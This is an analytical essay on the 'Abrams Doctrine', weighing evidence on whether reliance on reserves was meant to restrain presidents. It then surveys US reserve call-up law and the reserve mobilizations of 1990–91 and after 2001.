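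### What Abrams's colleagues and admirers said

The most direct testimony comes from General John Vessey, who had worked closely with Abrams and later became chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In a 1988 interview with Lewis Sorley, Abrams's biographer, the retired Vessey recalled that he and Abrams had discussed a force structure that would limit a president's power to make war, and said that Abrams had acted "with malice aforethought".

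The phrase reached print in Sorley's *Creighton Abrams and Active-Reserve Integration in Wartime* (1991). Sorley was convinced that Abrams had planned for the Army to be unable to go to war without its reserves, and he made the same case a year later in his biography of Abrams, *Thunderbolt*. Sorley was a retired Army lieutenant colonel who admired Abrams. Common Dreams' *The Pentagon Book Club* (2010), a critical essay on the military's reading habits, calls him Abrams's "chief booster". Sorley could still be right, but his admiration may have made him readier to accept an account that credited Abrams with so much foresight.

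Vessey's account carries weight because he knew Abrams and talked with him about the reorganization. But he was recalling conversations at least fourteen years old, and Harry Summers had already published much the same explanation in 1986. Vessey may have remembered accurately, or he may have read a later idea back into conversations about something else. Later writers who quote "malice aforethought" are repeating this one interview, so their books and articles are not additional evidence.

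A remark attributed to Abrams points the same way: "If we go to war again, we're taking the reserves with us." Pullen, an Army colonel, opens *Keep the Reserves in the Fight* with it, but he was writing an opinion piece about thirty years after Abrams ran the Army, and he does not say when Abrams made the remark or to whom. Even if the remark is genuine, Abrams could have meant several things by it. He had commanded American forces in Vietnam from 1968, when the Army was short of experienced soldiers, so he had good military reasons to want reservists in the next war. He may also have been promising the reserves that the Army would not leave them behind again. Pullen describes both the political and the budgetary explanations of Abrams's motives without choosing between them.

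Reynolds (2003), in *Reserve Components and the National Will*, quotes another undated remark, in which Abrams calls for making the Army's reliance on the Guard and Reserve "real" and says that if the reserves believe in it, it will be real for the country. This sounds more like a demand for proper equipment and training than a plan to restrain presidents. Reynolds, a National Guard officer, argues that the heavy use of reservists by 2003 was in principle what the Pentagon's leaders had hoped for after Vietnam. But the Army would have used its reserves just as heavily if those leaders had wanted only to save money.

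Some officers around Abrams wanted to avoid another Vietnam. Crane's *Avoiding Vietnam* (2002) mentions a group under Colonel Edward Astarita that advised Abrams to limit the Army's role in the Third World to little more than low-key visits and disaster relief. Summers was a member. This advice makes Vessey's account more believable because it shows that the idea of keeping the Army out of such wars was circulating on Abrams's staff, but it does not show that anyone proposed using the reserves to do so.

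### Summers's argument from Clausewitz

Summers was a major working for Abrams during the reorganization, so he could have seen the plan develop without hearing the general's private reasons. In his 1986 essay, he wrote that Abrams had deliberately built a force that could not enter sustained combat without calling up the reserves. According to Summers, the aim was to avoid repeating Vietnam, where the Army had fought without the explicit support of the people "as expressed by their representatives in Congress".

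The theory behind this came from *On Strategy*, Summers's early-1980s study of the Vietnam War. He took it from Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought Napoleon. Clausewitz described war as a "remarkable trinity" of violent passion, chance and policy, which he associated mainly with the people, the army and the government. In this theory, leaders have to keep the three in balance, and a government that goes to war without its people is likely to lose.

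Summers argued that Johnson had made a mistake by committing the Army without first committing the public, whose support for the war then declined. He thought an army could not sustain a long war without public commitment. For most of American history, the force structure had supplied that commitment because a big war required citizen soldiers. A reserve call-up would restore this connection between the Army and the public.

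Scholars have attacked several parts of this argument. Christopher Bassford and Edward Villacres point out that Clausewitz meant his trinity for analysing particular wars, not for describing a society. They suggest calling Summers's version, made up of the people, the army and the government, the "Summersian trinity". Andrew Krepinevich, an Army officer who wrote a history of the war, thought the Army had hastened the loss of public support by fighting the insurgents badly. If he is right, public support depends partly on how a war goes, and a call-up at the start cannot guarantee it.

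Some generals made a related demand, that the president, Congress and the public be united before any war. The political scientist Eliot Cohen objected that the United States had lacked such unity in every major war except the two world wars, and that soldiers who insisted on it would always have an excuse for failure.

Even if Summers was right about Vietnam, his theory explains only why someone might want an army that depends on reservists, not whether Abrams wanted one for that reason. Jones observes that *On Strategy* does not mention Abrams's reorganization, although it would have been an obvious example of a general restoring the lost connection. Summers may not yet have thought of the reorganization this way. Or he may have been discreet, since Crane believes that some of Abrams's subordinates understood from the beginning how the new structure would limit presidents but avoided saying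 so in public for about a decade.

### What the archives lack

Crane was well placed to look for written evidence because he had directed the Army's Military History Institute at Carlisle Barracks, Pennsylvania, which holds Abrams's papers. In 2002 he wrote that subordinates had attributed the motive to Abrams but that the available documents did not make it clear. Crane and Gentile were firmer in 2015, reporting that nobody mentioned the idea in congressional hearings, explanatory briefings or articles at the time, and that Abrams's subordinates did not mention it in a series of interviews recorded after his death. The earliest public statement that Crane and Gentile could find was Summers's essay, twelve years after Abrams died.

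Jones goes further and writes that Abrams's wish to preserve a large regular army "should not be a matter of historical debate". But he takes his claim about Abrams's papers from Crane, so he does not provide an independent check. The case against intent therefore relies heavily on one historian's search, which he later repeated or extended with a colleague, much as the case for intent relies heavily on one interview.

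Crane and Gentile also cite Schlesinger's view of Abrams as the model of a "good servant" who always deferred to civilian control. This is useful evidence of Abrams's character, but Abrams would have had to hide the plan from Schlesinger. If he had hidden it well, Schlesinger would have said the same thing.

The timing is stronger evidence against the claim that Abrams meant to tie presidents' hands, because the Army began moving support units into the reserves under Westmoreland, three years before Abrams became chief of staff. Other people also shaped the result. General DePuy, for example, told Sorley that the roundout brigades were his own idea. Abrams could still have sped up the transfers for political reasons, but his bargain over the Army's size was reason enough to do so.

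The Pentagon asked for the 1976 law that let presidents order limited call-ups without Congress. That also fits poorly with the idea that the Army as an institution wanted to restrain presidents, because defence officials who valued dependence on the reserves as a restraint would hardly have asked for a way round it. But Abrams had been dead for two years by then, so the request is weak evidence of his own views.

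### How much silence and memory prove

A general who planned to limit his commander in chief would have had good reason not to tell a congressional committee. Suppose a historian starts with a 50 percent estimate that the motive existed, and assumes that an officer with this motive would have kept it out of the official record nine times in ten. If the historian finds no mention of it there, the estimate falls only to about 47 percent.

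The interviews with subordinates should count for more, because Abrams was dead, the interviewers were fellow officers, and the subject was his life and work. If the historian thinks there was an even chance that somebody would have mentioned the motive if it existed, their silence lowers the probability that it did from 47 percent to about 31 percent. These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks the officers were still protecting the Army would choose others. Vessey's recollection raises the probability again, by an amount that depends on how much one trusts a memory that old.

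Vessey's account can also be reconciled with the lack of archival evidence. Two generals could have talked privately about how the new structure would affect a president, and been pleased about it, without putting it in a plan or telling the rest of the staff.

### A purpose, a side effect or a later justification

Restraining presidents was very unlikely to have been Abrams's main purpose, though it could have been a side effect that he welcomed or a justification that others added later. If the restraint had been impossible, for instance because Congress had already given presidents unlimited power to call up reservists, he would still have needed the new divisions and still lacked the regulars to support them, so he would almost certainly have moved the same units into the reserves. Nothing in the record suggests that he would have moved them if he had had regulars to spare.

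Tying presidents' hands could well have been a welcome side effect. Crane and Gentile allow for this, since they deny only that the political motive was dominant or primary. Vessey went further, saying that Abrams definitely intended the effect, but the milder version still fits most of what he remembered. It is probably the best reading of the evidence, though someone who gives Vessey's word more weight could reasonably conclude that the political motive mattered more.

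There is much stronger evidence that others later used restraint to justify the structure, because they did so in print. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that reserve leaders promoted the Abrams Doctrine because it justified their missions, protected some of their funding and helped them defend the size of their forces. In its statement for fiscal 2000, which Jones quotes, the National Guard claimed that the 1973 policy "was designed to gain popular support for military operations" by mobilizing Guard members from thousands of places. That is a way to win support for a war rather than a restraint on starting one. Laird and Schlesinger had written in their orders about reinforcing the active forces.

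### How the belief came to influence policy

General Edward Meyer, the Army's chief of staff until 1983, edited early drafts of Summers's *On Strategy* and sponsored its formal publication. The Army War College and the Army's staff college adopted the book as a text, and the other services' war colleges had followed by the time Meyer retired. Thousands of future commanders therefore learned that the government had gone wrong in Vietnam by leaving the people out, and were ready to believe that Abrams had fixed the problem. Academic historians were less impressed, and participants at a 1994 conference on the book had very little good to say about its history or its theory.

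By the late 1990s the belief had entered Pentagon planning. A major defence review in 1997 recommended cutting the reserves by 55,000 people, according to *The Reserves and Homeland Security*, a study from the Washington defence think tank CSBA. The proposal caused a bitter dispute between the Army's leaders and the National Guard. In April 1998 Defense Secretary William Cohen ordered a new study of how to use the reserves, partly to calm the dispute.

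The result was the Department of Defense's *Reserve Component Employment Study 2005*, which covered everything from homeland defence to two major wars at once. Its steering group included representatives of the National Guard Bureau and all the services' reserve components, as well as regulars and senior civilian officials. One option they considered was to meet the initial needs of smaller operations with active forces alone. This would have made deployments faster, but also let a president begin such an operation without calling up reserves.

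The study, as quoted by Crane and Gentile, acknowledged that reserve support units could not respond as fast as regular ones, but recommended keeping the existing balance between the two. It claimed that the policy existed to limit the executive branch's ability to send troops on substantial operations abroad without enough political support. If the Army moved the units back into the regular force, "this political 'check and balance' would no longer exist".

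The Pentagon thus gave up some speed to preserve a restraint on presidents that Abrams and the arrangement's other founders may not have intended 25 years earlier. The officials who endorsed this reasoning did intend to restrain presidents, but they were civilians and officers working for a secretary of defense, and so belonged to the branch of government that the arrangement was supposed to limit. The call-ups of 1990 and after 2001 are the best tests of whether it limited anyone.

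### May soldiers limit the people who command them?

Cohen, the political scientist, thought the story was true and found it alarming. He called the reorganization an extraordinary attempt by the military to "tie the hands of policymakers through the seemingly technical manipulation of organizational structures". In the American system, voters choose the president and Congress, and officers advise them and carry out their decisions. A general who secretly arranges the army so that his superiors cannot use it as they wish is making a political decision he was not elected to make. Wanting to protect the public does not justify this, because the next general might use the same method for a worse reason.

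Crane and Gentile raise a similar objection, jokingly inviting readers to look in their copies of the Constitution for a clause that creates this check on presidents. They find both explanations of the doctrine troubling, because either Abrams hid his real reasons from the civilians in charge, as Sorley's account implies, or later officials misrepresented history to protect policies they liked.

The main reply is that nobody hid the structure itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Army Active Component (AC)/Reserve Component (RC) Force Mix* (2014) explains that Congress can set the size of each component, decide how many units of each type go into it, and change the rules for calling them up. DePuy had told members of Congress how far the Army relied on reservists, and they later pushed even more units into the reserves. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, so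 Congress is entitled to raise one that cannot fight a large war without reservists.

This reply refutes the charge that the Army imposed the structure on an unwitting government, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that the Army concealed its motive. Members of Congress approved the transfers because they wanted more combat soldiers for the money, so their approval did not amount to agreeing to limit the president. If they had known of such a motive, some might have objected, while others, still angry about Vietnam, might have gladly voted for the transfers.

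If Vessey remembered correctly, Abrams showed his civilian superiors exactly what he was changing but kept one of his reasons to himself. That concealment matters less as time passes, because Summers's explanation has been public since 1986 and every Congress since then has been free to move the units back. Jones rejects the story about Abrams but still recommends that whoever designs the next such force structure make its motives public, so that the Army does not face the same suspicion again.

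## Who may order a call-up, and when Congress must agree

A president who needs reservists can nearly always call them up without a vote in Congress. In 1965, President Johnson would have had to declare a national emergency or ask Congress for a resolution. In 1976 Congress created a third route that requires neither, and it has expanded that route several times since. A call-up still requires a legal order, the second link in the chain from dependence to restraint, but hardly anyone outside the executive branch has to agree to it.

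### Five ways to bring reservists onto active duty

The main powers are in *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the part of the U.S. Code that governs the military. The table gives their limits as of 2026. A service secretary is the civilian head of the Army, Navy or Air Force. A combatant command is a headquarters that runs American operations in a region or a field such as transport.

| Section | Who orders | What must come first | Most people at once | Longest service | What Congress must do |
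|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12301(a) | Service secretary's delegate | War or emergency declared by Congress, or another law | No limit | Until six months after the war or emergency | Declare it or pass the law |
| 12301(d) | Service secretary's delegate | The reservist's consent, and the governor's for Guard members | No limit in the section | No limit in the section | Nothing under the section |
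| 12302 | Service secretary's delegate | Emergency declared by the president, or another law | 1,000,000 | 24 consecutive months | Nothing, if the president declares an emergency |
| 12304 | Secretary of defense, once the president authorizes it | President's finding that the active forces need reinforcement | 200,000 | 365 consecutive days | Nothing; it receives a report within 24 hours |
| 12304b | Service secretary | A preplanned mission for a combatant command, with its costs in the budget | 60,000 | 365 consecutive days | Nothing beyond the budget; it receives a written report |

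Section 12301(a) covers full mobilization and is the only one of the five that always requires Congress to act first. It also allows the services to call up retired reservists if they don't have enough other reservists. Congress last declared war in 1942.

Section 12302 covers what officials call partial mobilization, but its limit of one million exceeds the total number of reservists who train regularly. A president who declares an emergency could therefore call up all of them for two years. The emergency does not have to be a war. The orders listed under the U.S. Code's *Ready Reserve* section include one that Joe Biden issued in 2023 for operations against international drug trafficking. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution under the National Emergencies Act, but the president can veto the resolution.

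Section 12304 allows a call-up of up to 200,000 people without a declared emergency. Up to 30,000 of them may come from the Individual Ready Reserve, whose members do not train with a unit and have mostly left full-time or part-time service before their military obligation ran out. Nieberg (2026), in *Pentagon calls Individual Ready Reserve a ‘mobilization asset’ in new policy*, reports that the Pentagon now expects its war plans to account for these reservists. But under *Subtitle E* of the U.S. Code, which deals with the reserve components, section 12304 applies only to those who have volunteered for a special category. A president would normally have to declare an emergency to call up the others involuntarily.

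Congress added section 12304b in 2011 for routine missions that the services can plan well ahead. The U.S. Code's *Selected Reserve* section on these missions requires the budget to describe the mission, its cost and how long the reservists will serve. If the president's budget is late, the service secretary can send Congress these details separately. Congress can refuse the money, but members may approve a whole defence budget without considering a particular deployment in it. Together, the service secretaries can now call up more people than the president could under the 1976 law, and for four times as long.

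### How the president's own power grew

The temporary authority that Congress gave Johnson in 1966 ran out in June 1968. In 1976 Congress passed a permanent law, now section 12304, and has since changed the law's limits as follows.

| Year | Most reservists at once | Longest service | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 50,000 | 90 days | Congress creates the power |
| 1980 | 100,000 | 90 days | |
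| 1986 | 200,000 | 90 days, plus a possible 90 more | Congress needs a law to end a call-up |
| 1994 | 200,000 | 270 days | |
| 1997 | 200,000 | 270 days | Up to 30,000 may come from the Individual Ready Reserve |
| 2006 | 200,000 | 365 days | |
| 2011 | 200,000 | 365 consecutive days | The operational mission must be a "named" one |
| 2023 | 200,000 | 365 consecutive days | Congress drops the mission requirement and adds a power for cyber incidents |

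An April 2026 copy of the U.S. Code's *Selected Reserve and certain Individual Ready Reserve members* section lists no later amendment. Congress also doubled both 90-day periods for the Persian Gulf in November 1990, but only for the rest of the fiscal year. Altogether, the largest call-up a president could order without an emergency grew about sixteenfold, from 4.5 million days of service to 73 million.

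The Pentagon had wanted the 1976 law mainly for speed, and speed also seems to have mattered in 1980. The law that doubled the call-up limit to 100,000 that year also ended a requirement that reservists get a reasonable time to report in a full mobilization, and let the services set that time according to military need.

Each extension of the time reservists could serve let a president use more kinds of unit. The 1976 limit of 90 days gave him quick access to support units, such as a port company that might be useful within days, but little use of reserve combat brigades. Under that limit, some of the units that Johnson called up in 1968 would have gone home before they finished training.

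The 1986 change affected Congress more directly. Until then, both houses could end a call-up by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. Congress probably changed this because the Supreme Court had struck down a similar device in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) for bypassing the president's veto. Now Congress must pass a law to end a call-up, so a president who wants to keep reservists on duty can veto it and needs only 34 senators to prevent an override.

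The 2023 amendment removed a smaller obstacle, the requirement to tie a call-up to a specific operation. A 2020 order, archived on govinfo, had to name a counternarcotics operation in the Western Hemisphere, and it limited the call-up to 200 reservists. A president can now call up reservists after finding that the active forces need reinforcement. He still has to tell Congress why he acted and how he expects to use the reservists.

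These changes weakened restraints that relied on Congress's consent more than those that rely on publicity. In July 2023 Biden authorized the call-up of as many as 3,000 reservists for operations in Europe. Although this was a tiny fraction of the legal limit, *More military reservists to be sent to Europe, angering some in GOP* (Perez, 2023) reported objections from Republicans, whose agreement Biden did not need.

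There is also a case for making call-ups easy. If each one required a vote in Congress, Army planners could not count on having a reserve port battalion in time, and they might pay for a full-time one instead. A president might also find troops another way, as Johnson did with the draft. Easy call-ups help keep the Army dependent on its reserves, so that a president who goes to war has to disturb some civilian lives. This is a reasonable defence of the 1976 law but a weaker one of the later amendments, because by 1990 the Army already relied heavily on reservists even though call-ups had much tighter time limits.

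### Why volunteers attract less notice

Section 12301(d) lets a service put any willing reservist on active duty at any time. It requires neither the president's signature nor a report to Congress. The service can also keep a willing reservist on duty after a compulsory tour ends, so the 365-day and 24-month limits apply only to reservists who do not agree to stay.

Suppose the Army needs 300 truck drivers. If it calls up two companies, two towns lose many of their drivers in the same week, and local reporters have a departure ceremony to cover. If it instead finds 300 volunteers in 40 states, no town loses more than a few. Volunteers are also likely to be people whose jobs and families can spare them, so fewer complain to Congress.

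Even a hint of an involuntary call-up can attract attention. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the commander of the Marine Corps Reserve wrote to his troops asking whether their gear was packed and their families' affairs were in order. He had not called anyone up, but the letter caused a stir on social media, according to Military Times' *‘Prepare your family’* (2026).

Compulsion also gives critics a legal argument. Turley and Ewers (2026), in *Why It’s Wrong to Involuntarily Mobilize Reserve JAGs for Immigration Cases*, argue that the government may compel reservists, in this case military lawyers, only to provide forces for a war or national emergency. Section 12304 allows call-ups outside both, but the president would still have to find that the active forces needed reinforcement, which would be hard to argue for immigration cases. The objection would not apply if enough lawyers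 volunteered.

The Pentagon has reasons to prefer volunteers. The Reserve Forces Policy Board's *Reserve Component Programs* (2004), a report from the Pentagon's advisers on the reserves, recommended using more of them because involuntary call-ups were straining the force. The board also wanted the services to stop counting volunteers who served longer than 179 days toward active end strength, the limit on active-duty personnel, because a service already at that limit could not keep many long-term volunteers without giving up regulars.

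Congress now sets a separate yearly maximum for reservists on active duty for operational support, and the House Armed Services Committee included one in its draft of the 2026 defence act. The maximum gives Congress some control over the number of volunteers, but not over where they go. Volunteers are a poor substitute for whole units. If 70 members of a 100-person bridge company volunteer and the other 30 include its crane operators, the volunteers may not be able to build a bridge.

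### What governors can refuse

Governors cannot veto a compulsory call-up for war, because sections 12301(a), 12302 and 12304 do not require their consent. Their consent matters mainly when Guard members volunteer under section 12301(d), or when the federal government orders members to duty for up to 15 days a year, usually for training.

Some governors tried to use this power against Ronald Reagan's policy in Central America, and in 1985 the governors of California and Maine refused to let their Guard members train in Honduras. Congress responded in 1986 with the Montgomery Amendment, which bars governors from withholding consent to duty outside the United States because they object to its "location, purpose, type, or schedule".

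Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota sued after the federal government ordered some of his state's Guard members to Honduras for training, citing the clause of the Constitution that leaves militia training to the states. The Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously in *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990). Since 1933, people who join a state's Guard have also joined a federal reserve force, the National Guard of the United States. The Court reasoned that when the federal government orders them to active duty, they leave the state militia until that duty ends, so the clause does not protect the governor's control over them.

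The Court noted that a governor could still refuse if the duty would leave the state unable to respond to a local emergency. A governor who needed his engineers during a flood could keep them from volunteering for an exercise abroad, but he could not block a compulsory call-up. He also could not keep them home because he thought the exercise would lead to a war. Bills in some state legislatures are meant to give states more say.

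### 150,000 reservists for ten months

Suppose a president needs 150,000 reservists for an overseas operation that will last ten months (about 304 days). The limit under Section 12304b is 90,000 people too low. Section 12304 is enough, since it allows 50,000 more people and 61 more days than the operation needs. To use it, the president finds that the active forces need reinforcement, authorizes the secretary of defense to call up the reservists, and reports to Congress within 24 hours.

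The 61 days could be used up quickly, because the limit runs from the day reservists enter active duty and includes their training before they leave and any leave or processing after they return. If units need three months of training before a full ten months abroad, they will exceed 365 days. The president could send replacements partway through, but both groups would count toward the 200,000 while they overlapped, so he could have only 50,000 replacements on duty before some of the original reservists went home.

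The president could instead declare an emergency and use section 12302, which would let him call up far more people than he needs, for up to 24 months. Either way, Congress would not have to vote on the call-up unless he wanted more than a million people at once, wanted to compel the same reservists to serve for more than 24 months in a row, or needed retired reservists.

Congress would probably have to vote on money at some point, but members would find it hard to refuse pay and supplies to reservists already abroad. The War Powers Resolution would still apply, though it concerns the fighting rather than the call-up.

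The same operation would have been harder to staff a generation ago. The reservists would have had to go home about four months early under the 1986 rules and about one month early under the 1994 rules. Until 2006, the president would have had to replace them with other reservists, declare an emergency or ask Congress for authority.

A bill now before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Duty Status Reform Act* (2026), would rewrite all five powers and could restore the requirement for an emergency. According to HPPR's *U.S. Sen. Jerry Moran seeks to alter bewildering National Guard, Reserve duty-status* (2026), a companion Senate bill would replace about 30 kinds of reserve duty with four. Its supporters mostly stress fairer pay and benefits, though the president of the National Guard's lobbying association also said it would make the Guard "easier to access and employ".

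As introduced, the House bill would limit the 200,000-person power to cyber incidents and to emergencies involving weapons of mass destruction or terrorist attacks in the United States. For preplanned missions, it would replace the 60,000-person limit with a limit of 10 percent of each reserve component, or 13 percent if the secretary of defense approved. At present strengths, that is about 76,000 to 99,000 people in all. Neither power would provide 150,000 reservists for an ordinary war abroad, so the president would first have to declare an emergency, which he could still do without asking Congress.

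## What happened when reservists were called up in 1990 and after 2001

George H. W. Bush was the first president to use the call-up power that Congress created in 1976. Ronald Reagan had not used it when he sent troops to Lebanon and Grenada, nor had Bush when he invaded Panama. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and Bush needed reservists within three weeks.

### The call-ups of 1990 and 1991

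The Army began sending regulars to Saudi Arabia on 7 August to deter Iraq from going further. Bush authorized a call-up of reservists on 22 August. Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, then set a ceiling on how many the services could call up, and raised it three times. The ceilings below come from *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO).

| Date | Ceiling, all services | Ceiling, Army | What had just happened |
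|---|---|---|---|
| 23 August 1990 | 48,800 | 25,000 | Bush authorized a limited call-up |
| 14 November 1990 | 125,000 | 80,000 | Bush ordered a force large enough to attack |
| 1 December 1990 | 188,000 | 115,000 | The UN Security Council authorized force |
| 19 January 1991 | 360,000 | 220,000 | The air war began, and Bush invoked his broader call-up power |

The services called up about 213,000 reservists, which was below the last ceiling but more than five times as many as Lyndon Johnson had called up in 1968. Over 140,000 of them belonged to the Army, which sent about 74,000 to the Gulf. The others helped ship the force or filled the jobs that regulars had left in the United States and Europe.

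The Army could hardly begin some of its work without reservists. All the units that hold enemy prisoners were in the reserves. In August 1990 the active Army had one graves registration unit, which recovers and identifies the dead, and one water purification team. The Army also relied mostly on reservists to run ports, supply water and coordinate transport. By the end of the war it had sent all its heavy truck units, all its available water supply companies and nearly all its postal units, but only 4 of its 140 legal teams and about a fifth of its combat forces.

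Even so, the deployment started two weeks before the call-up. Regulars and reserve volunteers did some of the work of reservists who had not yet been called up, and Saudi Arabia provided meals, water, trucks and hospital beds. The Army could not find civilians to handle ammunition, so large amounts piled up at a Saudi port. One Army official told GAO that an attack or accident could have destroyed the whole port.

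Bush sent the combat troops before calling up reservists, and accepted the danger of leaving those troops short of support. By 22 August, refusing to call up reservists would have meant stranding soldiers already in the desert, which is much harder to argue for than staying at home. This is a serious weakness in the restraint, which depends on a president who lacks port crews and truck drivers having to call up reservists before he can send anyone.

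Officials seem to have expected the call-up to matter politically. One Army analyst calculated that the operation needed more than 80,000 support soldiers at the outset, over three times the first ceiling on the call-up. Army officials told GAO that starting small was reasonable because nobody knew how long the operation would last and the government still had to gauge public support. But officials limited the call-up rather than the deployment. To stay under the ceiling, the Army called up parts of units, such as the linguists from an intelligence team or part of a hospital. It also left behind the 377th Theater Army Area Command, a reserve headquarters that had trained for years to run supply in the region, and improvised a replacement from regulars.

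Bush was also slow to use his broader power. The Army's plans assumed he would invoke it within days of a limited call-up, but he waited almost five months, until the day after the bombing started. Congress had created the limited power partly so that a president would not have to declare an emergency that might look premature or provocative. The limited power let Bush assemble a very large force in stages, without a single order as large as the one Johnson had refused to give in 1965.

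### Whether the call-up produced the votes of January 1991

On 8 November, two days after the midterm elections, Bush announced he was enlarging the force so it could drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The Army's share would grow from a planned 4⅓ divisions to 7⅔. On 29 November the Security Council gave Iraq until 15 January to leave. Bush asked Congress for its support on 8 January. Congress authorized him to use force on 12 January, by 250 votes to 183 in the House and 52 to 47 in the Senate, where three switched votes would have defeated the resolution.

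Supporters of the Abrams Doctrine can cite this sequence as evidence. The country called up reservists, Congress held a real debate, and the war followed. By January 1991, members of Congress had constituents in the desert who had been teachers and mechanics the previous summer, and this probably affected how seriously they took the vote.

The dates suggest that the approach of war, more than the August call-up of reservists, led Congress to vote on whether to fight. The vote came after Bush had prepared an attack and the United Nations had set a deadline. Democrats controlled both houses, many people expected heavy casualties, and 54 members had sued Bush to stop him from attacking without congressional consent. Bush maintained that he did not need the vote, but he had good reason to want one before sending several hundred thousand Americans into battle, whether or not some of them were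 reservists. On 5 November, before it voted on the war, Congress also made the call-up easier by letting the Pentagon keep reservists from combat units on active duty for up to 360 days.

In other cases, call-ups and congressional authorization did not go together. In 1983 Congress authorized the Marines to stay in Lebanon for 18 months, although Reagan had called up no reservists. In the 1990s Bill Clinton called up reservists for Haiti, Bosnia and Kosovo, and Congress authorized none of those operations. The House split 213 to 213 on the air war over Kosovo, and Clinton continued the bombing. A call-up is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for authorization. It may have added to the pressure in 1990, but it is impossible to tell how much from that case, because a war large enough to alarm Congress was also large enough to need reservists.

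Dependence on reservists did not prevent the Gulf War, and there is little reason to think it made the war shorter. The ground war lasted about 100 hours because the Iraqi army collapsed and Bush stopped once Kuwait was free. The legal limit on reservists' service might have forced him to act if the wait had gone on. Those called up on 23 August under the ordinary rules would have been due home around 19 February, five days before the ground attack, but his order of 18 January removed that problem.

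The call-up made the preparations more public. But Jones quotes an analysis which found that support for Bush's policy fell sharply after August, that calling up large numbers of reservists did nothing to stop the fall, and that support recovered only when the fighting began.

### The brigades that stayed behind

For years the Army had told three National Guard brigades that they would go to war with active divisions. The 48th Infantry Brigade from Georgia completed the 24th Infantry Division, the 155th Armor Brigade from Mississippi completed the 1st Cavalry Division, and the 256th Infantry Brigade from Louisiana completed the 5th Infantry Division. The 24th Infantry Division and the 1st Cavalry Division left for the Gulf in August and September 1990 without their Guard brigades. The Army sent two active brigades instead, one of them the 197th Infantry Brigade.

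The head of the Army's Forces Command, which prepares units in the United States for deployment, blamed the 180-day legal limit then in force, under which a tank brigade would have spent much of its service training and waiting for ships. After Congress lengthened the limit for combat units, Cheney announced he would call up all three brigades. The 48th and 256th came onto active duty on 30 November and the 155th on 7 December.

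According to GAO's *National Guard* (1991), the commander of one National Guard brigade had reported that his unit needed 28 days of training after a call-up, and the commanders of two others had reported 40. The active Army did not trust these estimates and made its own. GAO later reported that the resulting training plans ran 91 to 135 days, more than three times as long as the commanders had estimated.

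The auditors found many problems that supported the longer plans. In two of the brigades, nearly 600 soldiers had to attend school to learn the jobs they already held. Too few mechanics could repair turrets, so armoured vehicles kept dropping out of exercises. Some crews had practised for years on the same firing range and knew where the targets would be. One brigade's supply clerks, new to the active Army's ordering system, ordered parts for M-60 tanks when the brigade had M-1s. About a third of the soldiers in the three brigades, over 4,000 people, had dental problems or incomplete dental records that barred them from deploying.

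Fixing these problems took almost 9,000 regular soldiers. The 48th and then the 155th went to the National Training Center in the California desert, where a force based there played the part of an Iraqi regiment. The active 4th Infantry Division lent so many officers and sergeants to the 155th that its own training was reduced to individual soldiers' skills.

The Army declared the 48th ready on 28 February 1991, 90 days after its call-up and the same day the fighting stopped. The 155th finished its training, but the Army never ruled on whether it was ready. The 256th was ordered home before its turn to train in the desert.

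The Pentagon thought GAO had generally overstated the trouble. Stephen Duncan, the assistant secretary for reserve affairs, replied that these brigades were meant to leave between 30 and 90 days after a crisis began, not on the first day. He added that there had been no definite need for Guard combat brigades before 8 November, and that more than 37,000 other Guard soldiers had gone to the Gulf, including two field artillery brigades. The Guard brigades and groups that deployed had left an average of 31 days after their call-up. When GAO reported that trainers had found a "so what" attitude among one brigade's sergeants, Duncan answered that this reflected one unit at one moment.

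Some of this is fair, especially the point about the artillery. But the 48th needed 90 days of training before it could start for the port, so it would have missed the window that Duncan himself described. GAO made a different objection, that the Army had never written down what a brigade had to do to count as ready. As a result, the Army could not prove that the 155th had fallen short. The Guard also had no proof that the 48th's 90 days would be enough next time, with fewer regulars free to help.

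In *Army Training* (1992), GAO compared the active replacements with the Guard brigades and found the replacements more proficient on almost every objective measure, as one would expect of full-time soldiers. GAO (1992) suggested in testimony that people may have expected too much of combat units that trained part-time. The Army tried a new training programme, but in *Army National Guard* (1995), GAO still considered it uncertain that Guard combat brigades could be ready for war within 90 days. Congress was still concerned in 1998, when it requested GAO's *National Guard* (1998), on whether the 48th's reported readiness in 1990 had been accurate.

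If Bush had called up the 48th on 22 August and it had needed the same 90 days, it would have been ready to fight around 20 November, three months before the ground war. But in August nobody knew that Iraq would stay in place for half a year, and the 24th Infantry Division wanted a third brigade at once.

The first link clearly failed in this episode. The Army had far more active combat units than it needed for this war, so it could replace a Guard tank brigade within weeks, but it could not replace the reservists who supplied water or guarded prisoners. Martin Binkin, a military analyst at the Brookings Institution, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that one had to be "very impressed with the total force concept, with one exception", meaning the three brigades.

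After the war, Army planners treated dependence on reservists as a fault to correct, and set out to reduce it in the first weeks of a crisis. The Army planned a force of five divisions that could deploy quickly, and identified 18,155 support positions for it that had been reserve missions. It intended to fill 13,710 of these with regulars it had been about to cut, most of them in Europe, and was considering moving the other 4,445 from the reserves into the active force. Under the plans that Cheney and General Colin Powell presented in March 1992, the roundout brigades would become extra brigades for divisions that were already complete.

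### An order given before the decision on Iraq

On 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, George W. Bush declared a national emergency and authorized a partial mobilization under section 12302. Congress authorized force against those responsible the same day. Bush expected the public to welcome a call-up and so had nothing to fear from ordering one, which makes Afghanistan a weak test of whether dependence on reservists restrains leaders.

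Bush did not need a new order to call up reservists for Iraq. The emergency he had declared over the September 11 attacks was still in force, and the Pentagon used it for both. He had met the legal requirement for a call-up eighteen months before the invasion, for a reason that almost nobody disputed. Iraq was therefore a weaker test of the Abrams Doctrine than it should have been, given that many Americans doubted the case for invading. Any later president could also use an open emergency to call up reservists for a different war.

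Congress voted to authorize force against Iraq in October 2002, by 296 to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. The largest call-ups for the invasion came afterwards, so they cannot have caused the vote, though members could guess that they were coming. In early 2003, Government Executive's *Guarded reservists* reported that the services had mobilized 17,000 more reservists in a single week, had nearly 100,000 on active duty, and had called up more than 144,000 since September 2001.

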